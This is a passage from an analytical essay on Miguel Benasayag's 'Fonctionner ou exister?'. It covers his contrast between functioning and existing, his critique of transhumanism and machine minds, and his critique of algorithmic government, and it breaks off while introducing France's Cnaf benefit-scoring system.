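# Miguel Benasayag's "Fonctionner ou exister?" and its critique of government by algorithm

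## The book, its author and the society it describes

*Fonctionner ou exister?* ("To function or to exist?") is a short philosophical essay by Miguel Benasayag, an Argentine-born philosopher and psychoanalyst who lives in France. Le Pommier published it in Paris in 2018. Benasayag argues that societies today judge people by how well they function, as an engineer judges a machine, and that this crowds out existing. He uses "existing" to mean living a situation from within, as a being with a body, limits and a history. He begins with old age and youth, then turns to the technically "augmented" human being and the digital systems that represent people as data.

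Benasayag draws on his own life for several of the book's examples. Born in Buenos Aires in 1953, he joined the armed wing of the People's Revolutionary Army (ERP), a left-wing guerrilla organisation, at eighteen, as Mazzeo (2023) recounts in *Miguel Benasayag malgrado tutto*. His captors tortured him, and he spent about four years in prison, or four and a half by his own account in Yaccar's (2023) interview for the newspaper *Página/12*. In 1978 he went into exile in France, where he has practised as a psychoanalyst, worked for many years in child psychiatry, and researched perception with the Chilean biologist Francisco Varela at the Pitié-Salpêtrière hospital in Paris. He later left that line of research. As he told Parera, Chelotti and Lera (2025) in *Lo vivo es aquello que no está totalmente sobredeterminado*, the theories then in fashion, which explained order as emerging from simple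 parts, were turning into a new form of mechanism, and he wanted to know what sets living beings apart.

Most of his recent books address that question. *Cerveau augmenté, homme diminué* ("Augmented brain, diminished human", 2016) examines what happens to brains when people couple them to digital devices. *La singularité du vivant* ("The singularity of the living", 2017) argues that living beings differ from machines in kind and not only in complexity. Mazzeo (2021), in *Miguel Benasayag, La singolarità del vivente*, calls it the provisional synthesis of more than twenty years of work. *La Tyrannie des algorithmes*, a dialogue with the anthropologist Régis Meyran, followed in 2019. *Fonctionner ou exister?* was published in French a year before that dialogue, although Gozalo Salellas (2023), in *La condición antropológica del hombre algorítmico*, treats the dialogue as the essay's starting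 point.

Vita e Pensiero published Eleonora Missana's Italian translation in March 2019. It has 102 pages, according to the bookshop Libreria Coletti's page on *Funzionare o esistere?*, and Lodigiani, in the notice *Funzionare o esistere?*, records a fifth reprint in May 2025. Prometeo's Spanish edition of 2021 also has 102 pages. The bookseller Herder lists it as *¿Funcionamos o existimos?* with a subtitle, "a response to algorithmic colonisation", that the French and Italian titles lack. The subtitle emphasises a theme that Benasayag reaches only around the middle of the book.

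The passages and page numbers below come from Marsiglia (2020), *Miguel Benasayag, Fonctionner ou exister?*, a review in the Italian journal *Filosofia* that quotes the Italian translation at length. Benasayag's interviews and a dialogue he published in 2015 add examples and arguments that may not be in the book.

### Old age and youth

Benasayag's first complaint is that society has turned elders (*anziani* in Italian) into old people (*vecchi*). He writes that in the industrial age old age meant no longer producing, but consumption is now what counts, and old people remain "incorporated" as long as they consume (p. 18). In Marsiglia's summary, old people who accept ageing without embarrassment become a nuisance because they remind everyone else that not everything is possible. Benasayag sees this reminder as the proper work of the old, whose "anthropological function", he writes, is to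 set limits (p. 57). Many of them would rather be as fluid and flexible as the economy requires everyone to be, which he thinks contradicts their role.

One of Benasayag's examples comes from his work with teams of gerontologists, who told him about very old or disabled people who take three hours to make a cup of coffee. Judged by its result, this is a dysfunction that a helper or a machine could remove. Benasayag told Yaccar that the coffee hardly matters, because the person is doing things for those three hours. Having someone or something else make the coffee would save time but also take away that activity.

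Benasayag had been making this diagnosis for some years. A talk he gave in Rimini in 2013, at a conference on care for the elderly, led to *C'è una vita prima della morte?* (Benasayag and Mazzeo, 2015), a book-length conversation with the editor Riccardo Mazzeo. In the first chapter, he describes visiting an indigenous village in Brazil with three French companions. The council of elders received them, and thirty or forty young people followed them into the house. One of the Frenchmen said he was pleased that so many young people had come to welcome them. This offended everybody, because in that village the honour lay in being welcomed by the elders. Benasayag comments that Europeans take the presence of young people as the sign that a group works, and see only lost possibilities when they look at an old person.

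The evidence for these claims is anecdotal, and the two texts explain the exclusion of old people slightly differently. The first explanation is mainly about the market. If consumption decides who belongs, old people can buy their place back, and a prosperous traveller of eighty should fare better than a poor man of sixty. In the 2015 conversation, Benasayag argues instead that a society where only the future counts excludes anyone with little of it left, however much they spend. This second explanation, which is mainly about time, is the one that connects the old with the young.

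Benasayag holds that the young are no longer allowed to be young, either. By a young person he means someone who sets out on their own path, makes the mistakes it requires, takes risks and squanders energy. Society, in the book's terms, asks them instead to run their lives as a balance of costs and benefits. Speaking from child psychiatry in the conversation with Mazzeo, he says that a child of six or seven who has not done the homework is told that life is hard and that unemployment awaits. Parents come to his consulting room in despair because a son will not get his diploma, and he wonders why one, two or three years of wandering should seem so dangerous to them that they would tear the boy to pieces over it. He draws on Georges Canguilhem, the French philosopher of medicine, for whom a healthy organism would sooner follow its own nature than protect its life and health no matter what.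 On this reading, an upbringing that removes every risk damages children's health, though it is meant to protect it.

Benasayag seems to have been struck most by an exchange with a group of young Catholics, who often asked him about the armed struggle against the Argentine military. One said he could not see the sense of it in cost-benefit terms. He reasoned that you oppose the dictatorship because you want democracy, but if they kill you, you have invested your whole life and may never see an equivalent return. Benasayag quotes this with amazement. He does not dispute the arithmetic, but he objects to asking how much effort today is worth for a given result tomorrow, because a person who keeps asking this never lives in the present.

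A sceptic could answer that parents who worry about diplomas are often right about the labour market, and that three years of wandering harm poor families far more than comfortable ones. Benasayag would have to reply that the worry may be accurate and still do harm. He told Yaccar that young people should avoid learning useful things and not be afraid of wasting time. That advice is easier to follow for those whose families can support them, and the passages on youth do not address this difference.

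### A present without a future

Benasayag thinks the same accounting makes love nearly impossible, since nothing is further from love than the pursuit of profit. He thinks it also dulls people's sense of the tragic. By tragedy he means "the subtle bond" that links all the entities in the world (p. 24). Without it, only what he calls the serious remains, meaning grave events that move people if they happen nearby, while even a distant genocide like the one in Rwanda leaves them untouched.

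Behind these losses Benasayag sees the loss of the future as modern societies understood it, a better tomorrow that gave direction to what people did today. When he began to study medicine, he told Yaccar, he would have said that there would be a cure for cancer by 2022. His friends joined guerrilla groups, moved to the country or made alternative theatre, and as he remembers it, they were all working towards the same promised future. He says that world lasted until the 1970s. The modern project had also aimed to do away with the negative side of life, and it failed. According to Marsiglia, Benasayag thinks the dominant response to this failure has been to declare that so-called intelligent machines have taken over the organisation of social life from humans. He calls the result "hypermodernity" because it pushes the modern programme further, whereas "postmodernity" would suggest that the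 programme had ended.

Benasayag writes that people are left with a kind of permanent immediacy, living in a present they have been cheated of. The project in whose name this happens offers no promise or utopia, only a world that functions smoothly: "We must function. Here is the perversion of present-day civilisation" (pp. 35 f.).

Benasayag says that the future has vanished, and also that people sacrifice the present to the future. These claims seem to contradict each other, but the 2015 conversation helps to reconcile them. In it, Jean-Michel Besnier, a philosopher at the Sorbonne, suggested that modern people treat life as a project and so keep putting off existence. Benasayag agreed that the idea of the project continually deprives them of the present. People still work towards future goals, such as tomorrow's qualification for a pupil or next year's assessment for an employee, but they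 no longer expect these efforts to add up to a better world.

The present that Benasayag recommends is different from the one he deplores. He told Yaccar that while he was in prison, his block learned that all the escape plans had failed. He asked himself what they were doing there, and found an enormous number of things to do: protecting comrades, sharing what each of them knew, thinking, learning. None of it got anyone out or hurt the dictatorship, but only one man in the block went mad. He adds that this was out of step with the time, since militants in those years did everything for the sake of the future. The story proves little about whole societies, but it makes clear what he means by inhabiting a present, which is doing what the situation allows without first asking what it will yield.

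Benasayag has not become more hopeful about the general trend. Puiggrós and Cannelotto's *Ya somos cyborgs* quotes him as saying in a 2025 interview that the paradigm of functioning won long ago.

### How limits come to look like faults

Once smooth running is the aim, anything that slows a process down counts as a defect. An ageing body, a grief that lasts too long and a pupil who learns at the wrong speed all become malfunctions to be repaired. Using the language of engineering, Benasayag told Ravet in 2017, in *Nous ne sommes pas des machines*, that people who work on a model of a living thing come to treat its inherent limits as "noise" and try to remove them to improve the model. He had just taken part in a public debate on genetically modified crops in Argentina, where a physicist called the opponents obscurantists. The quarrel over the crops mattered less to Benasayag than the habit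 of mind behind them, which is to mistake a model for the thing it represents and then correct the thing to fit the model.

Transhumanism carries this habit furthest. Its members believe that technology can and should free human beings from their biological limits, including ageing and, for some, death. Benasayag names the writer Laurent Alexandre, author of *La mort de la mort* ("The death of death"), as the movement's leading figure in France, though he concedes that Alexandre does not openly accept the label. In *Fonctionner ou exister?*, Benasayag sets out the reasoning of those he calls the merchants of transhumanism (p. 42). They see no qualitative difference between a living being and a machine, so they regard death as one more physiological process that somebody could change. They expect that we will sooner or later understand the mechanisms of life well enough to "repair" the defective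 ones, and that by correcting them one after another we may reach a day when we no longer die.

He attributes the appeal of this to fear. Societies that see their water, soil and air polluted want to escape, he told Ravet, and they throw themselves into a belief that facts do not affect. He told the magazine *Pratiques* (2017) that it was a new version of an old religious promise, that true life lies elsewhere and the body is a prison. This fits his account of the lost future rather well, because the promise has moved from politics to technology and now concerns the individual body. But his explanation is about motives, and leaves open whether the transhumanists are wrong about biology.

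Benasayag objects that transhumanists' programme would not deliver what they promise. He writes that the augmented human is "the transformation of man's biological and cultural nature into something else" (p. 43), whereas the term "augmented human" suggests the same being with more of something, such as memory or years of life. Transhumanists commonly reply that medicine has always augmented people, and point to spectacles and pacemakers. He answered in *Pratiques* that these belong to a medicine of repair, which is different from augmentation.

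His most fully developed example, given in that interview, is memory. He had studied two research programmes that aimed to modify memories, one in Buenos Aires using a beta-blocker drug and one in California using electrical changes to neurons. A healthy memory, he says, selects what it keeps, continues to alter it, and forgets whole stretches. It also makes someone the same person after twenty years, even though the matter of their body has changed. A technician who deleted painful memories or made memory unlimited would remove a limit that holds the person together. The worst experience of a life can later become its treasure, and someone who had such memories deleted for immediate comfort would be a patchwork with no identity of their own. Someone with unlimited memory, unable to forget, select or modify, would be in a kind of psychosis.

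Mazzeo connects this with a distinction Benasayag takes from Kant between a boundary and a limit. Human beings cross boundaries whenever they explore something new. A limit is part of what they are, and without it they would have no possibilities to explore. Benasayag himself says that meaning depends on limits. An entity that anyone could extend or rearrange at will would have nothing at stake in what happened to it.

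The memory argument is strong against the two extremes it describes. It is weaker against modest changes, such as a drug that made a healthy memory somewhat more retentive but left it free to select and forget. The line between repair and augmentation is also harder to draw than Benasayag allows. He told Yaccar that he got vaccinated during the pandemic, and a vaccine gives a healthy body a resistance it did not have before. He could answer that a vaccinated body still falls ill, ages and dies, so its limits have only moved. But then his objection to augmentation applies only to technologies that abolish a limit, and most of what laboratories and companies offer as enhancement does much less than that.

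Marsiglia closes his review with an example of his own that supports the same point. Alex Zanardi, the Paralympic champion, was in hospital in Siena in 2020 after a handbike accident, and people were praising him as proof that a human being can overcome all limits. Marsiglia disagrees, arguing that Zanardi had accepted a changed situation and set himself new challenges within it every day. He did so on a machine built for the purpose, which suggests that Benasayag opposes the device less than the idea of the body that comes with it. That idea rests on the first step of transhumanist reasoning, the claim that living beings and machines do not differ in kind.

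## What Benasayag means by functioning and existing

Benasayag thinks that this claim, too, confuses a description with the thing described. He defines his two terms near the end of the book (p. 92), in a passage that Marsiglia quotes. Functioning is "at most, a way of understanding and representing from outside" what goes on in a machine or a living being. Existing means grasping those processes, and the situations in which they happen, from within. A cardiologist can describe a frightened patient's heart by its rate, rhythm and output, and could describe an artificial pump in the same terms. The description is correct and useful, but it leaves out what the patient is going through. Benasayag objects only when someone treats it as complete.

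On this definition living beings function as well as exist, which readers often miss. Gozalo Salellas, in *La condición antropológica del hombre algorítmico*, sums up the debate as existing (the human) or functioning (the machine). The "or" in the title suggests that reading, and so does Benasayag at times. In a 2024 interview, Traces' *The machine of the world*, he said that a person's life "is to exist, not to function as a machine". In the book, though, he refuses to treat the two as a dichotomy, and wants to show that a conflict between them has to remain (pp. 100 f.). In 2025 he told Parera and colleagues more bluntly that nobody can radically oppose functioning to existing, because we function a great deal and exist only now and then. He often catches himself giving a good answer without having thought about it. In *El cerebro no piensa, piensa el cuerpo* (2024), extracts from their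 book, Benasayag and the Argentine essayist Ariel Pennisi say that someone who strings commonplaces into an article is like ChatGPT, and that people run on automatic like this most of the time.

The conflict between functioning and existing is a lasting one that can't be settled by giving each side its share. A family story Benasayag told Parera and colleagues helps explain why. For his mother's 94th birthday, his daughters spent two hours making a cake and got the kitchen filthy, and it occurred to none of them to buy one. Buying one would have been much better in time, cost and tidiness. Benasayag asks in the name of what anyone would turn down the easier way, and he thinks no discipline or moral rule can supply the answer. The conflict lasts because the easier way keeps being available, and people have to find an answer each time.

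Benasayag uses the terms less consistently than his definition suggests. He describes functioning and existing as two ways of understanding on page 92, but as two "ways of being" on page 100. According to the English abstract of Marsiglia's review, the book does not set up an "ontological" separation between them, yet Benasayag also holds that living beings and machines differ in kind, which is an ontological claim. The two positions are compatible if a living being both functions and exists, while a machine only functions. But he needs an argument beyond the definition to establish that a machine has no inside.

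"Existing" also has a wider and a narrower use. Benasayag seems to use the word both for a capacity that all living things have and for the moments when someone is fully exercising it. He told Parera and colleagues that every living being has a present, and he called this existing. But if people exist only now and then, a commuter on autopilot has a present without existing at that moment.

### What existing involves

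Most of the book's account of existing concerns the narrower use. It begins with the claim that the actor is always a situation, never a human being in isolation. Benasayag defines a situation as a composition of a landscape, living beings, inert matter and thought, combined in a way that is singular each time (p. 93). He reserves the word "individual" for someone who thinks and behaves as if independent of this context, and "person" for someone who does not. In *We are witnessing a massive delegation of brain functions to machines*, he gave Liaudat (2024) the example of playing the violin. While someone is playing, the instrument, the human being and the score are no longer three separate things, and the playing alters the connections in the player's brain.

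A computer can be part of a situation, since inert matter belongs to situations. Benasayag and Pennisi deny that a computer can take on a situation, because doing so means having a body, to which some things matter more than others.

Nobody chooses all the elements of a situation. Benasayag compares everything that ties a person to a place and makes them who they are to a hand of cards they are dealt at the start. The events of their life then rearrange the cards and combine them with whatever is present at the time (p. 66). He thinks it is bad faith to believe that a few labels can define a person completely, or to treat the original hand as a sentence passed on them. He told Puiggrós and Cannelotto that someone may discover an inherited pull towards cigarettes or drugs. He called this their destiny, but said it does not make the outcome inevitable, because they can still try to work out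 what to do about it. His formula in the book is that you must become what was written (p. 71). He also compares living beings to migratory birds, which become what they are through their journey (p. 55).

Benasayag concludes that what exists "does not exist in time, but produces time" (p. 84), so it is a mistake to think that anyone can gain or lose it. One way to understand this is to think of a wound healing or a child learning to read. The process determines how long each takes, and the clock only measures it. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, since a traveller stranded at an airport for six hours has lost something. It works better as a warning against treating a life as a stock of hours to be used efficiently.

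For Benasayag, existing is also a way of knowing. He separates understanding, which happens in a body in a particular place, from information, which reaches consciousness but, as he told Liaudat, changes nothing. He illustrated this for Parera and colleagues with the film *Hiroshima mon amour*, in which a French woman says she saw everything in Hiroshima and her Japanese lover answers that she saw nothing. Benasayag comments that if she had seen it, she would be a different person. One piece of information can cancel another, whereas an experience can only be transformed by further experience.

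Understanding in this sense can still be wrong or ugly. Benasayag admits that a racist's disgust is bodily too, and that he himself felt disgust at a Hindu feast where guests ate food covered in sauce with their hands, though he thought the custom perfectly good. His claim that information does not change people is harder to defend. In the same interview he describes a doctor who tells a patient, "You are going to die in four hours", and says this information might kill the patient. If it might, information does change people. A better claim would be that information changes people only when a body takes it up in a situation, which would still distinguish reading a death toll from losing a friend.

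Benasayag borrows three kinds of knowledge from the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza and presents them as stages in which a person's concerns widen and become less personal (pp. 78 f.). People with the first kind are centred on themselves. Those with the second can place themselves among other beings and things. The third comes only at certain moments, when someone steps back from themselves, takes the point of view of the situation and acts accordingly.

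Benasayag freely adapts Spinoza's three kinds of knowledge. In the *Ethics*, the first kind is opinion, drawn from hearsay and haphazard experience. The second is reasoning from notions common to all things, and the third is an intuitive grasp of particular things as following from God or Nature. Benasayag replaces God or Nature with the situation, and turns a ranking of knowledge into a way out of self-centredness. He also ranks bodily experience much higher than Spinoza, who saw haphazard experience as the source of error.

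Benasayag says that moving beyond the first stage takes courage, because people who stop seeing themselves as the centre have to accept how fragile they are. Marsiglia explains this courage as daring to inhabit the situations that make us up. This courage is the opposite of the attitude behind the augmented human.

### The computer that wins at go

Benasayag's best-known example against that attitude comes from a neuroscience meeting in Nice, about a year before he described it to *Pratiques*. One guest was a go player who had lost to a computer but didn't resent it, because he now worked for the company that made it. The other speakers agreed that computers would always win and that researchers would end up modelling everything. Benasayag said that computers had been winning at chess for twenty years and would now win at go, a far more complex game. He added that a lift also raises much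 more weight than a man, but he had never concluded from this that the lift replaces the man.

A machine can beat people at a task without replacing them, just as a Ferrari outruns a sprinter without putting an end to running. Benasayag then goes further, saying that the computer has never won at go because it has never played. Playing means wanting to explore possibilities that are not immediately useful, and it answers a need that animals share. The machine has neither the desire nor the need, and nothing in it could notice that it is playing. It calculates, and people describe the result as a victory. Mazzeo quotes a similar passage from *La singularité du vivant*, in which Benasayag separates a system's operations from the meaning of an action. That passage is about AlphaGo, the program that beat the European go champion in 2015.

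The example does show that performing well at a game is different from playing it. A child who loses every game of draughts is still playing, while a table of perfect moves isn't, however often it wins. So a victory alone doesn't show that the winner does what a human player does.

Benasayag needs two further assumptions to show that a machine could never play, that playing requires desire and that desire requires a living unity. He defends the second by arguing that a lift has no such unity. A lift is nothing without a motor, and the lift and the motor need a building, so no single thing carried the suitcases. But a human being also fails this test. A person needs air, food and gut bacteria, and Benasayag himself insists that no organism exists apart from its surroundings. Depending on other things therefore cannot be what deprives the lift of unity, and he has to explain what kind of unity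 an organism has that a lift lacks.

### What might set living beings apart

He worked out his answer partly by breaking with Francisco Varela, a biologist he had studied perception with. Varela and his colleague Humberto Maturana defined living things by autopoiesis, or self-production. A cell, for example, is a network of reactions that keeps producing its own parts and membrane. Benasayag told Parera and colleagues that he found the concept fertile, but that it left out heredity and produced an "operational closure" that shut out life's other characteristics. He feared that it opened the way for the neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux, who wanted to abolish the border between the mental and the neural and, in Benasayag's account, thought the neural worked like a computer.

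The worry has some basis. Varela and Maturana published a computer simulation of a simple autopoietic system in 1974, and a definition of life that a program can satisfy does not distinguish living things from programs. But the worry is less fair as a judgement on Varela, who later became a leading critic of the idea that the mind is a computer. He argued, much as Benasayag does, that thinking depends on a living body acting in its world.

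Benasayag replaces autopoiesis with a distinction from Kant's third *Critique* between an organism and an aggregate. He told Traces that the parts of an organism exist for and through one another, and that each follows both its own nature and that of the whole. An aggregate is a sum of functions. The 2025 article *El colonialismo algorítmico y la singularidad de lo vivo* adds a practical test: an engineer can always attach another module to a machine, but adding to a living being beyond a certain point diminishes it. The machine therefore lacks "the whole", which no further component would supply. When Madrussan asked him in *Colonizzati e pensanti* whether machines might one day become self-aware, he answered that a consciousness module would be one more app, because the great difference is the body.

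In *La singularité du vivant*, Mazzeo reports, Benasayag also argues that an organism stays itself by constantly replacing its matter, as a newborn baby soon replaces nearly all its cells, while stones and computers last only as long as they keep their parts. This contrast fits a laptop better than a large online service, which keeps running for years while technicians replace every machine it runs on. Benasayag could reply that an organism renews itself, while the service depends on technicians. That is a good reply, but it relies on self-production, the idea he had found insufficient in Varela.

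He also claims that something in living beings resists modelling. He told Liaudat that a digital model represents something continuous as separate points. Engineers can add points until the gaps stop mattering for a given purpose, as they do with recorded music, so he would have to show that the gaps always matter when modelling a brain. He reminded Ravet that, as Alan Turing admitted, not everything is calculable even in arithmetic. This limits what computers can do, but it does not show that brains can do more. Benasayag seems aware that his case is incomplete. He conceded to Traces that the qualitative difference is very hard to affirm scientifically, and blamed this on scientific reasoning being limited to what can be measured.

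### If a machine copied every function

The researchers Benasayag argues with do not see this as a difficulty. He described their programme to *Pratiques* through an imaginary man called Robert. A laboratory records all the information in Robert's brain and runs it on a machine with learning algorithms, so that the copy keeps learning about the world and about his family. The question is then whether Robert is in the decaying brain or in the machine. When Benasayag tells colleagues that they cannot model a brain completely, they ask him on what grounds he says so, and whether God forbids it. At Nice they conceded that meaning was still missing and said they would have to model that too.

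Their confidence rests on functionalism, the view that a state is a pain or a desire because of what causes it, what it leads to, and how it connects with other states. What the state is made of doesn't matter. A computer model of a storm doesn't make anything wet, but a computer model of addition really does add, and functionalists think minds are more like addition.

The philosopher David Chalmers argued for a related conclusion in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). He imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips, each of which responds to its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did. The person's behaviour never changes, even once the whole brain is silicon. If experience has disappeared by then, it either vanished all at once or faded. If it vanished all at once, then replacing a single neuron can end a person's entire inner life.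 If it faded, someone halfway through would have only a dim experience of red while sincerely judging it to be vivid, and would be wrong about this despite reasoning perfectly well. Chalmers finds both options implausible and concludes that experience remains as long as the brain's detailed functional organization does. He claims only that experience accompanies this organization in our world, not that experience is nothing but function.

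In the case of go, the argument concerns what happens to the desire to play. If the silicon player still seeks out opponents, sulks after a defeat and lies awake over a bad move, what has been lost, and at which chip was it lost?

Benasayag could reply by drawing on what he told Ravet, that the brain's anatomy changes constantly with what a person thinks and feels, and that the body thinks, not the brain. If each part takes its role from the whole organism, a chip with a fixed set of responses could not stand in for a neuron, and the surgeons could not replace even the first one. This casts serious doubt on whether anyone could carry out the replacement. It does not settle the question of principle, because a functionalist can ask for chips that change as neurons do and then extend the procedure to the glands and the gut. Benasayag can then only repeat that existing is lived from within and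 that no copy of the functions would have it, which presupposes his answer to the central question.

To his credit, Benasayag calls the singularity of the living a hypothesis. In the 2025 article he defends it as a wager, arguing that if it is true, a society that models everything is endangering a form of life it cannot see, whereas if it is false, a few overcautious researchers have wasted their time. He understates the harm in the second case, since patients would be harmed if such caution led a hospital to turn down a useful device. The wager also gives a reason to be careful but no reason to think the hypothesis is true.

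### Machines that create

Benasayag no longer argues, as many people in his position still do, that machines cannot create. He told Parera and colleagues in 2025 that purely mechanical processes can create, although people had assumed that creation needed a soul or a spirit, something that escapes mechanism. He also told Madrussan that an algorithm can produce something totally new. He still denies that the product means anything to the machine. Benasayag and Pennisi give the example of a program that can assemble a poem about a sunset in any style. They argue that the result is a poem only for a living being, just as the sunset is beautiful only for someone who is there to see it.

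For this reason, strong performance by today's AI does not refute the distinction. Benasayag readily grants that machines function, and he would count writing, drawing or proving theorems as functioning, however well a system does them. Such results leave open whether the system experiences anything. Functionalists can agree, because Chalmers's argument concerns a copy that preserves the brain's organisation neuron by neuron, while a language model uses quite different internal processes to match some of what people produce.

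If nothing an algorithm achieves can count against this position, then an algorithm's failures can't support it either, and Benasayag sometimes overlooks this. He and Pennisi write that ChatGPT will never be able to handle "frontier situations", such as the shift away from figurative painting around 1900, because it always looks for the best configuration of what it already has. This is a prediction about performance, and it fits poorly with his admission that algorithms make wholly new things. If a program started a style that painters then took up, the prediction would be wrong, but his claim about the poem would be unaffected.

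## How the distinction becomes a critique of government by algorithm

Benasayag's political argument depends more on how institutions use descriptions of people than on what machines can do. He builds it in four steps between pages 46 and 91 of *Fonctionner ou exister?*, which Marsiglia traces in the review *Miguel Benasayag, Fonctionner ou exister?*. A fifth step, about how decisions get made, can be inferred from these four, but Marsiglia does not attribute it to him.

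### From a model of the world to a profile

The argument starts from modelling, which means representing a thing as data and rules so that someone can calculate, copy and change it. Digital modelling assumes, Benasayag writes, that "all that exists is reducible, modellable and reproducible" by algorithms (p. 46). He adds that "reproducible" here means open to modification and enhancement. Modelling therefore involves power, because people make these models to intervene in what they represent, not just to describe it as a street map does. When they build something from the model, they create an "interface" that is neither the living thing nor a pure abstraction (p. 50). A credit rating might be an example, since it is distinct from the borrower but a bank can refuse the borrower a mortgage because of it.

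When we describe a person as a list of separate items, it is easy to think of the person that way too. Benasayag calls the result the modular human, an assembly of "units of functioning" resembling machine components, which the economy puts together according to its needs (p. 56). In 2024 he gave Liaudat the example of competence-based teaching, which he said takes useless skills out of children and puts useful ones in, under slogans such as "learn to learn" and "learn to forget what you learned". He thinks that people who ask whether AI will replace the doctor or the teacher have already accepted this picture. Skills can be separated to some extent, and a nurse who retrains as a teacher keeps some and drops others. But the picture misleads when a planner assumes that this rearrangement does the nurse no harm.

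Modules lend themselves to testing, and in Marsiglia's summary, nobody escapes evaluation any longer. People have come to want it because they hope to be high-performing machines, but Benasayag thinks it keeps them from "living and ageing in the joy of acting" (p. 62). He told Liaudat that state schools work less well than private ones and that this is their advantage, because children there meet other cultures and real conflict. He also argues that if schools in Patagonia and Berlin teach and test the same things, the Patagonian child is worse off, because knowledge that suits Berlin is disabling in Patagonia. But without any common test, a ministry might not notice if children in Patagonia weren't learning to read.

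The book's last step concerns how people see themselves. The person, who belongs to a situation, has given way to the individual, who wants to be autonomous and deals with others through contracts, which an individual can at least refuse to sign. The individual is now giving way to the profile, a human being as "pure exteriority", transparent to everyone and visible to every control (p. 91). People who see themselves as profiles think of themselves as small nodes through which information circulates. Benasayag defines functioning as a view from outside (p. 92), and a profile is such a view of a person, mistaken for the person.

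If institutions know people only as profiles, their decisions ignore whatever nobody recorded. A care service that logs only whether the coffee got made has no record of the three hours an old person spent making it. This criticism doesn't depend on Benasayag's thesis that living beings differ in kind from machines, because someone who believes a machine could feel pain can still agree that a file leaves out most of a person's life.

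### Government as the explicit subject

Governments and elections, which barely appear in the passages that Marsiglia quotes, become the subject of the 2019 dialogue *La Tyrannie des algorithmes*. According to Fondazione Pirelli, which reviewed the book, Benasayag argues that societies now entrust important political and economic decisions to calculation and mass data collection, and that this undermines democracy. The bookshop Libreria Coletti describes his target as a "pseudo-rational" handling of cause and effect that takes no account of individual and social "bodies". This is close to the inference about profiles, since a profile leaves out the body.

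In *Il faut imposer l'altérité au monde digital* (Berthier, 2021), Benasayag gives the example of a public plan that closes maternity wards wherever the statistics show too few births, without considering whether bodies will suffer. The plan leaves out the women who want to give birth there, and he expects resistance to start with them. An official could apply such a rule by hand, though, so the example concerns government by statistics, which is much older than computers. Health authorities also tend to defend closures on grounds of safety, because a team that delivers few babies gets little practice with rare emergencies. This argument is also about bodies, so Benasayag's criticism applies to a planner who looks only at the number of births.

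In the same interview he compares rule by algorithm with the dictatorships of Argentina and Chile. Under those dictatorships, fascists, the hard right and Catholic fundamentalists were on one side and the people on the other, so everyone knew whom to fight. "I'm hardly going to get angry with my computer," he says of rule by algorithm. He also thinks every dictatorship has to win consent. The Argentine junta tried to win it with the 1978 World Cup and then the Falklands war, but rule by algorithm already has everyone's consent, including his own, since he uses digital tools too. He mentions tourists in the Alps who are delighted that rescuers can locate them at all times.

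Benasayag supports the contrast by saying that he never met anyone in Argentina who favoured the dictatorship. But he spent the junta's first two years in prison and then left the country, so he had little chance to meet its supporters. The word "consent" also covers too many different situations here. The tourist wants to be tracked, but most people who carry a phone merely put up with it, and someone who applies for housing benefit has agreed to very little by filling in the form.

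His third complaint is about expertise. During the pandemic, he told Berthier, citizens kept hearing that they had nothing to say because they knew nothing about the subject. By that rule they could not speak about anything, since they aren't economists or engineers either. They could only vote every five years for whoever seemed nicest to carry out the only economic programme on offer. This is an objection to technocracy rather than to algorithms, since the experts were people. It is a good objection if it separates how a virus spreads, which specialists know better, from whether a dying woman's children may visit her, on which they have no special authority.

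### What he takes from Antoinette Rouvroy

Berthier had asked how "algorithmic governmentality" threatens democracy. The term comes from Antoinette Rouvroy, a legal scholar at the University of Namur in Belgium. She adapted it from Michel Foucault, who used "governmentality" for the ways power shapes people's conduct. Rouvroy set out her account in *Des machines et des hommes* (Rouvroy and Ehrenberg, 2021), where she and Ehrenberg debated what the new machines do to people's ability to govern themselves.

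Traditional statisticians first agree on categories, such as "unemployed", and then collect data to fill them. With massive data, Rouvroy says, the order is reversed. Organisations collect everything, and the groupings emerge from the processing. A piece of data means nothing alone and becomes useful only when it correlates with others. Nobody needs a theory of why the correlation holds, because the resulting model is neither true nor false, only reliable enough to justify acting on it. Officials can then act on what people might do and avoid the uncomfortable work of interpreting and deciding. Rouvroy warns that the more data there is, the more correlations will appear by chance. Officials who act on those correlations are relying on luck while believing they have become more rational.

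She also explains better than Benasayag why people accept this. They hate being treated as an average, and a profile that adjusts to their behaviour seems tailored to them alone. Her example is insurance. If everyone paid their own "real cost", updated daily, people would no longer share one another's risks. She imagines policyholders paying someone to jog wearing their fitness bracelet, which would improve their profile without improving their health.

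In the 2021 interview, Benasayag takes only one idea from Rouvroy, that democracy becomes hollower the more he hands his decisions to machines connected to databases. The two differ considerably on causes. Rouvroy faults these systems for losing interest in causes, while Benasayag, according to descriptions of *La Tyrannie des algorithmes*, objects to a crude, linear logic of cause and effect. Rouvroy is also more cautious. She regards algorithmic governmentality as a layer added to older forms of government that still continue, and says she is not at all opposed to algorithms.

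Alain Ehrenberg, a French sociologist, sees the machines more as aids to autonomy. One of his examples is a workshop at Nantes University Hospital where autistic teenagers, working in pairs with a carer, program a small robot to act out a story they have invented. The teenagers have to adjust to each other and ask the roboticist for help. Some families discovered abilities they had never suspected. Ehrenberg thought that he and Rouvroy were looking at different levels of the same thing, and she replied that it depends on the use.

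He was answering Rouvroy, and neither of them mentions Benasayag, but one of his remarks applies to Benasayag too. He says that debates about neuroscience repeat themselves when people answer a mythology of the brain with a "counter-mythology of the subject". Benasayag's idea of existing, as something lived from within that no model can capture, can look like such a counter-mythology. Benasayag's best reply is that he takes the actor to be a situation, not an inner subject. The room in Nantes, with its teenagers, carers, story and robot, is a situation in this sense. He could welcome it, but then he could no longer speak of "the algorithmic world" as one thing with one effect.

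### A score for benefit claimants

France's family benefits office, the Cnaf, uses a score to choose which claimants to check. The score is a good test of Benasayag's argument because a court case has made much about it public. He does not seem to have written about it, and the application of his steps to it is this report's own. Much of the detail comes from the organisations suing the Cnaf, which quote the parts of its defence that suit them.

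Every month the system analyses data on more than 32 million people and calculates over 13 million scores, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), a statement by La Quadrature du Net, the French digital rights association that brought the case with fourteen others. A score closer to 1 means the office is more likely to have overpaid the claimant, according to the application published in English by Amnesty International (2024). The score therefore predicts overpayment rather than fraud as such, and an overpayment may come from an honest mistake.

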